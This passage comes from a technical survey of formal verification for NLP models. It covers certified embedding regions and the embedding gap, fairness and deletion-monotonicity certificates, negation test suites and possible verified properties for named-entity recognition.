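In 2022 they also tried much larger regions. One box around all the positive training questions contained 74% of the positive test questions, but also 7% of the negative ones. After they rotated the data and shrank the box to exclude every negative training question, it still contained 39% of the positive test questions and none of the negative ones. The network correctly labelled all the positive questions inside the box, but the verifier could not prove the label for the whole box.

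Casadio and colleagues obtained the first proofs after reducing the vectors from 384 numbers to 30 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They verified two boxes, one containing six sentences and the other three. The three were "who am i chatting with?", the same question without the question mark, and a version with "iwth" for "with". Even these proofs worked only for networks trained to be robust.

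### From a sentence to a box

The later method builds a separate box for each sentence. It starts by generating variants at three levels:

- Character edits insert, delete, replace, swap or repeat a letter.
- Word edits delete or repeat a word, change the word order, negate a verb, or change its tense or number.
- Sentence edits rewrite the whole text with a language model. Casadio and colleagues first used Polyjuice, which is based on GPT-2, and later Vicuna, a 2023 chatbot that they asked to rephrase each sentence five times.

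The encoder turns the original and its variants into vectors, each again reduced to 30 numbers. The program then draws a box around the vectors, here called a hyper-rectangle, as Jia and colleagues did for single words. A convex hull, the smallest convex shape around them, would fit more closely, but the time to compute it grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Rotating the data makes the boxes tighter. Suppose three variants have the vectors (1, 1), (2, 2.2) and (3, 2.9). The smallest upright box around them is 2 wide and 1.9 high, with an area of 3.8. Most of it is empty because the points lie close to a diagonal. Rotating the data by 45 degrees first reduces the box to about 2.76 by 0.21, with an area of just under 0.6. The actual method uses singular value decomposition to find the directions of greatest variation and line them up with the axes.

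The classifier passes the 30 numbers through 128 hidden ReLU units and produces two scores. It has about 4,200 parameters, compared with 22 million in the smallest encoder that Casadio and colleagues used. They used two verifiers, ERAN and Marabou, to try to prove that the classifier gives the positive label everywhere in each box. ERAN relies on linear relaxation and is sound but incomplete, while Marabou is complete. The network is linear for any fixed choice of which ReLU units output zero, so Marabou solves linear problems, splitting them into cases where necessary.

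### More proofs or more sentences

Casadio and colleagues call the share of regions that a verifier proves *verifiability*. A high value is easy to get with tiny regions, so they added a second measure, *generalisability*:

generalisability = (new sentences whose vectors lie in at least one region) / (all new sentences).

The new sentences are further variants generated from the positive sentences in the training data. The table compares the types of region for a classifier with ordinary training. All figures are percentages, and a dash means no result was reported.

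| Task | Region | Proved by ERAN | Proved by Marabou | New variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.67 | – | 1.95 |
| Robot | cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0.00 | 1.79 | 38.47 |
| Robot | boxes around word edits | 1.80 | 11.69 | 47.67 |
| Robot | one large box | 0.00 | – | 50.91 |
| Medical | cubes, ε = 0.005 | 97.86 | – | 0.09 |
| Medical | cubes, ε = 0.05 | 5.00 | 37.96 | 28.49 |
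| Medical | boxes around Polyjuice rewrites | 50.09 | 61.57 | 28.74 |
| Medical | one large box | 0.00 | – | 37.13 |

ERAN verified nearly all of the small medical cubes, but together they contained only 10 of 11,209 new variants. The larger cubes contained many more variants and were much harder to verify.

Boxes built from variants did better on both measures. For the robot questions, the average box around word edits had about the same volume as a cube with ε = 0.05, but Marabou proved more than six times as many boxes as cubes, and the boxes contained more of the new variants. The shape of a region therefore matters as well as its size. The average Polyjuice box had 200 times the volume of the larger cube, and Marabou proved more of those boxes too.

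The last column counts every region, whether or not a verifier proved it. The one large box for robot questions contains half of the new variants, but no proof covers any of them. Marabou proved only 11.69% of the word-edit boxes, so 47.67% is not the share of variants with a guarantee.

### Training against attacks inside the box

To get more proofs, Casadio and colleagues trained the classifier on the worst points that an attack could find inside each box. The attack is a version of projected gradient descent, and it repeats the step

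x ← proj(x + γ · sign(g)),

where x is the current vector and g is the gradient, which shows how the loss changes with each number in x. The step moves every number in the direction that increases the loss, and "proj" brings the vector back if it has left the box. The step size γ has a separate value for each dimension, because a box can be wide in one direction and narrow in another. Unlike the guaranteed bounds in the certified training of 2019, an attack can miss the worst point, so the verifier still has to check the trained network.

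The next table shows the percentage of boxes that Marabou proved and the accuracy on unaltered test sentences.

| Training | Robot, word-edit boxes: proved | Robot: accuracy | Medical, Polyjuice boxes: proved | Medical: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.69 | 93.57 | 61.57 | 94.49 |
| Variants added to the data | 11.30 | 94.59 | 38.22 | 93.19 |
| Attacks in cubes, ε = 0.05 | 41.93 | 92.24 | 66.22 | 95.04 |
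| Attacks in boxes around variants | 45.12 | 92.37 | 82.24 | 93.49 |

Adding variants to the training data did not help, and on the medical task it greatly reduced the number of proofs. Training against attacks helped a lot and reduced accuracy by at most about one point.

Casadio and colleagues conclude that the training works because it attacks within the boxes around variants. The medical results in the table support this, since the boxes gave 16 points more than the cubes. For the robot questions, however, ordinary cubes account for 30 of the 33 points gained. The comparison also depends on the verifier. When ERAN checked the medical Polyjuice boxes, it proved 59.76% for the network trained on cubes and 57.36% for the one trained on boxes.

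α,β-CROWN proved 88.41% of those same boxes for the Polyjuice-trained network, compared with Marabou's 82.24%. The α,β-CROWN verifier combines linear relaxation with branch and bound, which splits undecided problems into smaller ones. Marabou is complete, so it must have left some provable boxes undecided, presumably because it ran out of time.

### The safeNLP benchmark

Casadio and colleagues used this method to create safeNLP, which they contributed to the annual competition for verification tools in 2024 as its first text benchmark. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the benchmark has two networks, one for each task. Each positive sentence has one region in 30 dimensions, which is the smallest box containing the vectors of all its variants, including Vicuna's rewrites. The specification requires the network to assign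 the positive label to every point in that region.

A competing tool receives a small network and 30 lower and 30 upper limits, but no text or encoder. ANTONIO writes the network and limits in the competition's standard file formats, so developers of image verifiers can take part without changing their programs. The benchmark was still in use in the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe.

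### The embedding gap

Most vectors in a verified box are not the embedding of any sentence, and nobody can invert the encoder to list the sentences whose embeddings are in the box. The second part of the embedding gap is that the encoder may put sentences with different meanings close together.

Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with the question "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" Vicuna rephrased it as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the listener is human. If the vector of this paraphrase lies in a verified box around the original, the network provably labels the paraphrase as a question about identity. The proof is valid, but the specification requires the wrong label for the paraphrase.

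They present this as a hypothetical case, but their method makes such cases likely. It draws each box around the rewrites themselves, so the box contains any faulty rewrite used to draw it. Two people checked a sample of 50 Vicuna rewrites for each task. For the robot questions, one judged that 20% no longer deserved the positive label, and the other judged that 24% no longer did. If a fifth of the rewrites are faulty and the faults are independent, about two-thirds of boxes with five rewrites contain at least one faulty rewrite. This estimate is rough because the sample was small and the two people often disagreed about individual sentences.

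A rewrite can also keep the right label but be of little use. Vicuna turned the query "Hair loss!" into "Baldness is upon thee!", which few patients would write. Including the rewrite's vector can enlarge the box and make the proof harder without covering realistic queries.

### Measuring the gap

Casadio and colleagues argue that papers should measure and report this problem. Their measure, *embedding error*, is the percentage of regions that contain at least one vector from a sentence of another class. To find such sentences, they generated variants of the negative examples in each collection, 40,270 for the robot task and 12,709 for the medical task.

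Embedding errors were rare. In the worst case, three of the 3,400 boxes for robot questions contained a negative sentence, an embedding error of 0.09%. One of these sentences was "You a chump", a variant of "Are you a chump?". No verified medical box contained a negative sentence.

The figure of 0.09% understates the problem for two reasons. First, the errors come only from the roughly 740 boxes that Marabou proved, but the calculation divides by all 3,400. Dividing by the proved boxes gives 0.4%. Second, the measure counts only sentences derived from negative examples. A rewrite of a positive question that has lost its original meaning does not count as an error, even though it is inside the box. This is why the embedding error can be below 0.1% even when a fifth of the sampled rewrites have the wrong label.

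To remove faulty variants, Casadio and colleagues tried a filter based on cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They discarded every variant whose similarity to the original was 0.6 or less. With the smallest encoder, this removed a third of Vicuna's rewrites of robot questions and raised the share of boxes proved from 15.92% to 21.89%.

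However, the filter uses the encoder to detect the encoder's own mistakes. Of 17,340 word-level variants of robot questions, only 131 failed the test. About 2,890 of the 17,340 should be negations, one for each question, so at least 95% of the negations must have passed. This is harmless when the task is to recognise robot questions, but if the encoder treats reviews the same way, the filter would accept "The film was not good" as a variant of "The film was good".

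*Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It compared sentences with short statements that either belonged to them or did not. The cosine similarity was between 0.68 and 0.71 in both cases, so a threshold of 0.6 would have accepted every statement. The task was different, but the result shows that a high cosine similarity need not mean that one text supports another. Some certificates depend on cosine similarity even more directly. For example, *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) assumes that cosine similarity measures how strongly an input expresses a concept.

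### Which sentences the proof covers

Let E be the encoder, N the small classifier and B a box. The verifier proves that

N(v) is positive for every vector v in B.

The complete system labels a sentence x by computing N(E(x)), so the proof applies to x only if E(x) lies in B. The proof does not show that the embedding of a new paraphrase will lie in B. Even changing one letter could move the embedding out of B, and the verifier cannot rule this out because it does not analyse how edits to a sentence change the encoder's output.

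Jia and colleagues' 2019 synonym certificates are stronger in this respect because their boxes contained every permitted substitute. Casadio and colleagues build each box from the original sentence and at most 16 sampled variants. Checking those sentences doesn't require a verifier, since running the system on each of them, at most 17 in total, gives a complete answer. The proof is useful only for other sentences whose vectors fall inside the box.

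The experiments make it hard to tell how many such sentences there are. With Vicuna's rewrites included, the proved boxes contained 19.00% of the variants of robot questions and 70.05% of the variants of medical queries. But Casadio and colleagues define these test variants the same way as the variants they used to build the boxes, with 16 per sentence in both cases. If the two sets are the same, every proved box contains its own variants by construction, and these percentages mostly reflect the share of boxes proved. That share was 15.92% for robot questions and 70.61% for medical queries, which fits this explanation.

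The earlier experiment with the larger cubes and word-edit boxes used new variants of the same training sentences. A more convincing test would be to collect questions from people who had not seen the training data and count how many fall in verified boxes. The 2022 study counted how many separate test questions fell in its boxes, but those boxes were too large to verify.

### Using the classifier as a filter

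Casadio and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers may never scale to the size of language models. They propose placing the small classifier in front of a chatbot as a filter. If the classifier recognises a medical query or a question about identity, the system sends the query to a tightly controlled program instead of the language model.

The embedding gap is less harmful in this use, because a chatbot that discloses unnecessarily that it is a machine causes little trouble, while one that fails to disclose it may break the law. Verifying only the positive class rules out failures to disclose for every sentence whose vector lies in a proved box. With a sentiment classifier, often neither error is safer, because calling a bad review good can be as harmful as calling a good one bad.

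Only test results cover questions outside the proved boxes. With the smallest encoder, training on boxes that included Vicuna's rewrites raised the share of robot questions that the classifier caught from 91.29% to 98.63%, and from 71.86% to 94.66% when the test questions also contained edits and rewrites. But false alarms became more common. Of the unaltered sentences that the classifier flagged, the share that were robot questions fell from 95.68% to 84.97%. An operator might reasonably care more about these figures than about the number of boxes proved.

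Casadio and colleagues also suggest using the proved boxes alongside the classifier to catch more questions, but this cannot catch any extra, because a box counts as proved only if the classifier already gives the positive label everywhere inside it. The proof is useful before deployment, as evidence that the classifier has no hidden failures in those regions.

The verifier does not analyse the encoder, so in principle the filter can use an encoder of any size, but larger encoders gave fewer proofs. For medical queries, Marabou proved more than 70% of the boxes with the 22-million-parameter encoder after training against attacks, but at most 25% with two GPT-based encoders of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. The boxes for the GPT-based encoders had at least 10⁵² times the volume, which in 30 dimensions requires each side to be only about 50 to 70 times as long. Part of the difference may come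 from the scale of the vectors.

Someone who wants to know whether an encoder suits this method can test it directly on a list of edits. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) uses one list of edits that preserve the meaning and another of edits that change it. It compares the largest movement caused by the first list with the smallest caused by the second:

Δ² = (smallest meaning-changing movement)² − (largest meaning-preserving movement)².

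Suppose replacing a word with a synonym moves a review's vector by 0.3 and adding "not" moves it by 0.2. Then Δ² is 0.2² − 0.3² = −0.05, and any ball around the original that includes the synonym version also includes the negated review. If Δ² were positive, a ball could include the first and exclude the second, though this would hold only for the edits on the lists. This check needs no verifier, so a developer could run it before drawing any boxes.

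## Gender terms, negation and deleted words

The certificates described so far guarantee that a label stays the same after rewording, typing errors or small changes to a vector. Other requirements depend on what a change means. Swapping "he" for "she" should not affect a prediction of someone's income, deleting evidence should not make a model more confident, and adding "not" should often reverse the label. Researchers have proved the first property for small transformers and the second for a small attention model, but the evidence on negation comes almost entirely from tests.

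### Placing gender words close together

Chen and colleagues certify that a transformer gives the same answer when gendered words change. They first train an embedding in which these words almost coincide. They then try to prove that the label stays the same throughout a region that contains all of these words.

The embedding learns from pairs of words. If d is the distance between the two vectors, the loss is

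αd for a related pair, such as "king" and "queen",

max(0, m − d) for an unrelated pair.

The first term pulls related words together, and the second separates unrelated words until they are at least m apart. For the gender words, α is 1,000 and m is 1. Moving a related pair closer by 0.001 therefore lowers the loss as much as moving an unrelated pair apart by 1. A second round of training does the same for ordinary synonyms, with a much weaker pull. The vectors then stay fixed while the transformer learns its task.

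That task is to predict from 1994 US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The data are tables, so a template turns each record into a sentence with parts such as "sex is female, marital status is Divorced". The transformers have 8 or 10 layers, but each word vector has only 8 numbers, compared with 256 in the transformers of Shi and colleagues.

For each sentence, the verifier lets every number in every word vector vary by up to ε and encloses the possible outputs in a zonotope. A binary search finds the certified radius, ε_max. The sentence receives a fairness certificate if

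δ ≤ ε_max,

where δ is the largest difference in any single number between the vectors of related words. The fairness score is the share of sentences with a certificate.

Chen and colleagues took the 50 nearest neighbours of "male" and of "female" as the related words, which gave a δ of 0.0003. On 20 sentences, the 8-layer model had a fairness score of 100% and the 10-layer model had 20%, though both had a test accuracy of 88%. A 3-layer model for detecting toxic comments, with a δ of 0.0045, scored 75% on another 20 sentences.

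### What a fairness score of 100% covers

The score depends on the list of related words. For the 8-layer model, ε_max ranged from 0.00040 to 0.00112, so every sentence passed. But the list includes "wife" but not "husband", and the vectors of these two words differ by up to 0.0006. Some census sentences contain "relationship is Husband", and changing the sex consistently would mean replacing that word too. Three of the 20 sentences have an ε_max too small to cover this swap, which would reduce the score to 85%. Extending the list to 150 neighbours also gives 85%. With 200 neighbours, δ rises to 0.02 and no sentence passes.

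The 20 sentences came from the training data and had 20 tokens each. Chen and colleagues print a full census sentence that has 43 words and gives the person's sex in the 22nd word. If they shortened the sentences by cutting off the end, some may no longer have mentioned sex.

The invariance comes mostly from how the embedding was trained. The numbers in the word vectors span a range of 3.43, so a difference of 0.0003 is about one part in 11,000. A transformer could treat "male" and "female" differently only if its output changed extremely steeply between them. A developer who gave all gendered words exactly the same vector would get perfect invariance without a verifier. In either case, the model can still infer a person's sex from other fields, such as occupation, so the certificate does not rule out indirect discrimination.

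Chen and colleagues describe the 10-layer model, which scored 20%, as less fair than the 8-layer model. But they also acknowledge that their verifier can fail to certify fair models, so the score doesn't show that the 10-layer model is unfair. Bounds usually loosen with depth, which could explain the drop. Running the model on every combination of words would settle the question for real words. A sentence with two gendered words and 51 options for each has 2,601 combinations, which a network this small could process quickly.

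The toxicity specification is doubtful because it treats "gay" as a toxic term, which the embedding places within 0.0045 of common insults. A certificate then guarantees that replacing an insult with "gay", or the reverse, never changes the label. A classifier could pass this test even if it flags harmless comments about gay people, and would fail if it correctly distinguished those comments from insults.

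All these certificates compare versions of one text, whereas other definitions of fairness compare groups, for example by requiring equal error rates for men and women. *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?* (2021) found that certified training against word substitutions also improved group measures of fairness on several classification tasks, though the training does not guarantee this improvement.

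### Averaging over gender variants

In *Metamorphic Testing and Certified Mitigation of Fairness Violations in NLP Models*, Ma, Wang and Liu (2020) worked with sentiment classifiers whose internals may be secret. Metamorphic testing checks a relation between outputs when the correct output is unknown. For example, a program that computes sines should give the same result for x and π − x. For the sentiment classifiers, the relation is that changing gender should not change the sentiment label.

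Their program finds words for people using a knowledge graph, a database of relations between concepts. It then changes the noun ("actor" to "actress") or inserts an adjective ("soldiers" to "male soldiers"). It produced 174,183 variants from 20,000 IMDB reviews, about 10 for each review that mentioned a person. The commercial services could not accept some of the texts because of length limits.

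| Classifier | Variants tested | Label changed | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 28,425 | 197 | 0.69 |
| Google | 30,504 | 140 | 0.46 |
| Microsoft | 28,721 | 104 | 0.36 |
| Convolutional network | 174,183 | 1,111 | 0.64 |
| Logistic regression | 174,183 | 1,322 | 0.76 |

In one review, replacing "uncle" with "aunt" changed Amazon's label from negative to positive. These are results for 2020 services.

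To reduce the failures, Ma and colleagues replace each score with a weighted average over the text and its k variants. The aim is that for any two of these k + 1 texts, the averaged scores satisfy

f(x) ≤ e^ε · f(x′).

One weighting that achieves this gives the submitted text a weight of e^ε / (e^ε + k) and each of the k variants a weight of 1 / (e^ε + k). Suppose the "uncle" version has a positive score of 0.4 and the "aunt" version 0.7, and the label is positive above 0.5. With ε = 0.1, the averaged scores are about 0.54 and 0.56, so both versions are labelled positive. With ε = 0, all weights are equal and the two scores are identical.

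At ε = 0.1, averaging removed a mean of more than 98% of the violations. Adding the variants to the logistic regression's training data removed 76.6%. Averaging requires about 11 calls to the classifier per review instead of one, but no access to the classifier's weights.

The guarantee covers only variants that the program generates, and it assumes that the program uses the same set of texts whichever variant the user submits. This isn't always true. The program inserts adjectives only before nouns that don't already have one, so it turns "soldiers" into "male soldiers", but this step doesn't turn "male soldiers" back into "soldiers". Two users who submit these two versions can therefore get averages over different sets, and the inequality then doesn't apply to their results. Mapping every version to one shared set would fix this.

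### Deleting words should not raise confidence

Most of the properties above guard against models that react too much to a change, but a model can also react too little. *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions* (Welbl, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies this second problem in natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither.

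In one example, the premise describes a little boy in a blue shirt holding a toy, and the hypothesis says that a boy dressed in blue holds a toy. The model predicted entailment with 86.4% confidence. Deleting some words from the premise raised its confidence to 91.9%, although less evidence remained. For a fifth of the test examples in SNLI, a standard entailment dataset, a search could delete at least 78% of the premise without reducing the model's confidence.

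Welbl and colleagues therefore specified that

P(y | x′) ≤ P(y | x)

for every x′ that results from deleting words from the premise, where y is the label predicted for the full text x. This is a directional property with a fixed x, so the verifier needs only an upper limit on the left-hand side. A 20-word premise has about a million reduced versions, and the longest texts in the experiment had 48 words.

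The model they verified, the decomposable attention model, compares every premise word with every hypothesis word. Each hypothesis word receives a weighted average of the premise vectors, and deleting a premise word changes the weights. If the deleted word r had weight w(r), each remaining weight becomes

w′(j) = w(j) / (1 − w(r)).

If three words have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, deleting the third changes the other two weights to 0.625 and 0.375. The verifier can calculate this exactly for each single deletion and take the lowest and highest results. For several deletions at once, it can use the range of the values being combined, because a weighted average always stays within that range. If the first numbers in three word vectors are −1, 0.5 and 2, their weighted average lies between −1 and 2 whichever words remain. Interval bound propagation then carries these limits through the rest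 of the network.

The table gives percentages of SNLI examples. An example counts as proved only if the prediction is also correct. "Search" is the percentage for which a heuristic search found no violation, so the true value for all premises lies between the second and third columns. For texts of up to 12 tokens, Welbl and colleagues could check every deletion.

| Training | Accuracy | Proved | Search | Short texts: proved | Short texts: every deletion |
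|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.22 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 4.34 | 5.13 |
| Random deletions added | 76.37 | 5.09 | 6.27 | 6.48 | 8.59 |
| Adversarial | 76.09 | 5.48 | 23.76 | 5.13 | 31.90 |
| Certified | 75.51 | 18.36 | 19.26 | 19.29 | 20.68 |

The low figure for ordinary training reflects real failures, unlike the uncertain 20% in the gender experiment. The search found violations for nearly all the examples the verifier could not prove. On short texts, the required property held for 31.90% of answers after adversarial training and 20.68% after certified training, but the interval bounds were too loose to prove most of the adversarial training result.

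Verifying 300 examples took 3 seconds, compared with 505 seconds for the search and almost 13 hours for an exhaustive check capped at 200,000 versions per example. Accuracy fell more on MNLI, a collection of longer and more varied texts. Certified training raised the proved share there from 7.77% to 17.44% but lowered accuracy from 60.00% to 44.95%.

These shares are low partly because the property has no tolerance, so even a rise in confidence from 86.4% to 86.5% is a violation. Welbl and colleagues also mention exceptions to the property. Deleting "not" can change the meaning, and deleting a qualifier such as "somewhat" can justifiably raise confidence, though they found such qualifiers very rare in their data.

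### The sentiment version

For sentiment, exceptions would be common. Deleting "but the ending is dull" from a favourable review should raise the positive score. In a simple classifier that adds up one weight per word, deleting any word with a negative weight raises the positive score. Such a classifier would violate the property on almost every mixed review, even though its behaviour is correct.

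A better specification limits the deletions. For a review labelled positive, let D be the words of praise that no negation or sarcasm affects. The requirement is then

p(x′) ≤ p(x)

for every x′ that results from deleting words in D, where p is the positive score. For a negative review, D would contain the words of criticism and p would be the negative score. Someone has to choose D, but the resulting set is often small. A review with 10 such words has 1,024 versions, counting the original, so one can check all of them with any classifier that gives repeatable scores. Bounds would be useful for longer reviews or for certified training.

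ARC's deletion certificates only require that deleting stop words leaves the label unchanged, while this property requires that deleting relevant words changes the score in the right direction.

### Tests of negation and added phrases

Ribeiro and colleagues built their test suites with CheckList, a method that organises tests by language skill. It has a separate type of test for cases where the correct label is known, such as a simple negated sentence. The next table gives failure rates, in per cent, for three commercial services in late 2019 and two research models trained on SST.

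| Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | 96.8 | 90.8 | 81.6 | 55.4 | 54.8 |
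| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| Adding praise, such as "You are extraordinary.", lowers the score | 12.6 | 12.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 10.2 |

Ordinary test data hid these weaknesses. On the SST validation sentences that contain a negation, BERT was 91.5% accurate and RoBERTa 93.9%.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, tested whether robustness training helps with such sentences. They wrote templates for negation, mixed sentiment and sarcasm, and used them to compare small networks given ordinary training with small networks given interval-based certified training. On the negation templates, the fully connected networks averaged 40% accuracy with ordinary training and 39% or 42% with certified training, depending on the size of the region. Certified training raised the convolutional networks' average from 38% to 50%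 or 47%, no better than guessing between two labels. On mixed sentiment, certified training reduced the accuracy of the fully connected networks from 47% to below 30%.

The result is weaker evidence about synonym certificates than it may seem. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska trained for robustness to changes of at most 0.01 in each number of a word vector, in an embedding about 3.17 wide, rather than to changes within boxes around listed synonyms. Still, there is little reason to expect better results from synonym training, which also rewards the model for keeping its label and never for reversing it.

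They propose *semantic robustness* as a better goal. A linguistic rule turns a text into variants that show a particular phenomenon, and the model should do about as well on these as on the original task:

average performance on the variants ≥ p − τ,

where p is the original performance and τ a tolerance. This definition allows the correct label to change. But it limits an average, so a model can satisfy it and still fail on individual variants. A worst-case guarantee would require the correct label for every variant.

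### Current models

The failure rates from 2019 are a poor guide to today's best models. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) tested language models on posts that included a set of difficult sarcastic examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 100% of them and GPT-5 Mini 99.0%, but GPT-5 Nano only 4.6%. Price does not explain the difference, because Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite also reached 100% and cost only slightly more than GPT-5 Nano. All these models now have successors. *Emo-Jev* (2026) still includes sarcasm and sentiment in its tests of newer models such as GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

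Negation can still cause inconsistent answers. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports large differences in accuracy between questions with the same content, depending on whether the negation was a prefix or the word "not". A comparable pair for sentiment would be "unpleasant" and "not pleasant", though the size of the effect may differ because the paper tested logical inference.

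Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, accept that the largest models may handle negation better, but argue that smaller ones still need attention because they cost less to run. Size matters even more for verification, because bound-based verifiers can only handle networks far smaller than the models that do well on negation tests. Even with a good specification for negation, a verifier might therefore mostly find counterexamples.

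### Why negation is hard to specify

A verifier can use the same mathematics to check that a label changes when it should. If S contains negated versions of a favourable review, the verifier can try to prove that the classifier scores "negative" above "positive" for every text in S. The hard part is defining S and the required label.

An invariance specification needs no correct label, because it only compares the new prediction with the old one. A negation specification has to define when the label should change, and inserting "not" does not reliably change the sentiment. "I can't recommend this film enough" and "Not only is the cast good, the script is too" are both praise. In "I did not see it in a cinema, but it was good", the negation has no effect on the sentiment.

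Even in simple sentences, negation need not reverse the sentiment. Ribeiro and colleagues accept either "positive" or "neutral" for "The food is not poor." In one template, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska require "positive" for sentences such as "This horror movie is not extremely bad", which is debatable. The rule is also easy to write down wrongly, and a verifier would enforce it as written. *Multilingual CheckList* (2022) says that negated praise should be positive or neutral, but its example should be negative or neutral.

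Sarcasm is harder still, because the same words can be sincere in one context and sarcastic in another. "Great, another delay" is probably a complaint, but someone hoping for more time might mean it. A specification for single sentences cannot define the correct label in such cases.

### Templates as finite specifications

A template avoids part of the problem by defining the sentences first. Ribeiro and colleagues use

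I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}.

Combining 10 negations, 20 verbs and 50 things gives 10,000 sentences. A person can inspect the lists and require "negative" or "neutral" for every sentence. If the classifier is repeatable and always gives an allowed label, the test is a complete proof for this set. The test requires no bounds, has no embedding gap and works on commercial services. Any sentence that fails is an exact counterexample.

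The same method applies to other properties in this section. The census sentences also come from a template, so one could switch "male" and "female" in every record and compare the two predictions. To check that criticism never raises the score of a particular review, one can append each phrase from a fixed list of criticisms. With twenty phrases, this takes 20 extra runs, and testing every ordered sequence of three phrases takes 8,000. Ribeiro and colleagues found bias in BERT by filling in the template "I am a {protected group} {noun}". The model always predicted a negative sentiment for "black", "atheist", "gay" and "lesbian", but a positive one for "Asian" and "straight".

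The effort lies in finding the right templates. In a two-hour study with 18 participants, those who used CheckList's skills and templates wrote 13.5 tests on average and found 6.2 significant bugs in a model that compares questions. Those without them wrote 5.8 tests and found 2.2 bugs. A Microsoft team that had already tested its sentiment service extensively still found new bugs in a five-hour session. The team also thought of cases that Ribeiro and colleagues had missed, such as "I wish it was good", which is negative but contains no negation word.

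A proof for one template does not apply to others. RoBERTa failed on 2.6% of the simple sentences with negated criticism and on 30.2% of the sentences with a long insertion between the negation and the praise. Real reviews combine many constructions, so few of them match any template exactly.

Large templates can produce too many sentences to enumerate. Six slots with 50 words each give about 15.6 billion sentences, which would take six months to check at 1,000 per second. Bounds could then replace enumeration. If every slot takes exactly one token, each position has its own list of words, and Jia and colleagues enclosed this kind of set in one box per word. Phrases of different lengths, such as "didn't" and "can't say I", shift the later positions, but one can write a separate template for each length. The verifier would then prove that an allowed label scores highest everywhere in the boxes.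 The remaining obstacle is precision, because a box around many different verbs or nouns is much larger than one around a few synonyms.

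## Named entity recognition: what could be proved and what has only been tested

Every certificate described so far covers a single label for a whole text or pair of texts. The studies that Casadio and colleagues tabulate in their survey of text verification have the same limit, and none deals with entity recognition. Searches for certified entity recognition, part-of-speech tagging and token labelling also found no published method.

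Researchers have tested entity recognisers by misspelling words, swapping names and rephrasing sentences. Existing methods could prove many of the properties these tests check, at least for one sentence at a time. Another property holds for every possible text if the recogniser's last step enforces it.

### Four properties worth proving

Let f_i(x) be the tag that a recogniser gives to word i of sentence x.

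The typo property requires that misspelling one word leave the tags of all the others unchanged. For every permitted misspelling x′ of word j,

f_i(x′) = f_i(x) for all i ≠ j.

The name property requires that when one person's name replaces another, the recogniser still labels the new name as a person. It should tag the first word of the new name B-PER and any remaining words I-PER, and every word outside the name should keep its tag.

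The insertion property requires that a new word outside any name shift the later tags by one place. If the word goes in at position j, then

f_i(x′) = f_i(x) for i < j, f_j(x′) = O, and f_{i+1}(x′) = f_i(x) for i ≥ j.

Legality requires the tag sequence to be well formed under the BIO scheme. If f_i(x) is I-X for some entity type X, then i > 1 and f_{i−1}(x) is B-X or I-X.

Legality is the only property with no exceptions. Inserting "Street" after "Washington" can change the correct tag from person to location, so the insertion property needs a list of harmless words, such as "reportedly". One wrong letter turns "Iran" into "Ivan", which is a reason for the typo property to ignore the misspelt word's tag. But exempting only that word is not enough inside longer names. If a typo in "Del" makes the recogniser tag it as O, "Bosque" can no longer legally be I-PER, so its tag has to change too.

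For mild typos, one could require the misspelt word to keep its tag too. *NAT* (Namysl, Behnke and Köhler, 2020) assumes that a word's correct label stays the same if no more than about 20% of its characters are wrong. One wrong letter is within that limit for "Bosque" but not for "Del".

A recogniser that tags every word as O satisfies all four properties, so, as with certified accuracy, only correctly tagged names should count.

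### Legal tags for every text

With four entity types, there are 81 ordered pairs of neighbouring tags. The BIO rule forbids 28 of them, because each of the four I tags has seven forbidden predecessors. *Optimizing small BERTs trained for German NER* (2021) records such pairs in a matrix. The decoder, which turns the network's scores into tags, only has to skip these pairs, as Lester noted, and avoid starting with an I tag. A legal sequence always exists because O can follow any tag.

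An ordinary conditional random field (CRF), a common type of decoder, does not rule out illegal sequences. It scores a whole tag sequence y as

S(y) = Σ P(i, y_i) + Σ A(y_{i−1}, y_i),

where P is the network's score for a tag at one word and A is a learned score for two neighbouring tags. The CRF in *Neural Architectures for Named Entity Recognition* (2016) considers all sequences, including illegal ones, so its training only encourages legal output.

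*Constrained Decoding for Computationally Efficient Named Entity Recognition Taggers* (2020) gives illegal tag pairs a large negative score, which also works for networks trained without a CRF. The penalty has to be large enough to outweigh the network's own scores. If it is 10 and a sequence with one illegal pair would otherwise score 12 more than the best legal sequence, the decoder still outputs an illegal sequence.

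*Constraining Linear-chain CRFs to Regular Languages* (2021) prevents forbidden label sequences by giving them a probability of zero. The method can also enforce more complicated rules, such as an even number of names in a sentence. It could guarantee that a recogniser marks exactly one buyer in a contract, but not that it marks the right one.

### Checking every variant of a sentence

The other three properties concern one sentence and its variants, and there may be few enough variants to check every one. The table gives examples for a sentence of 20 words and 100 letters.

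| Property | Permitted changes | Variants to check |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | one wrong, missing or extra letter | at most 5,720 |
| Insertion | any of 1,000 harmless words in any of 21 places | at most 21,000 |
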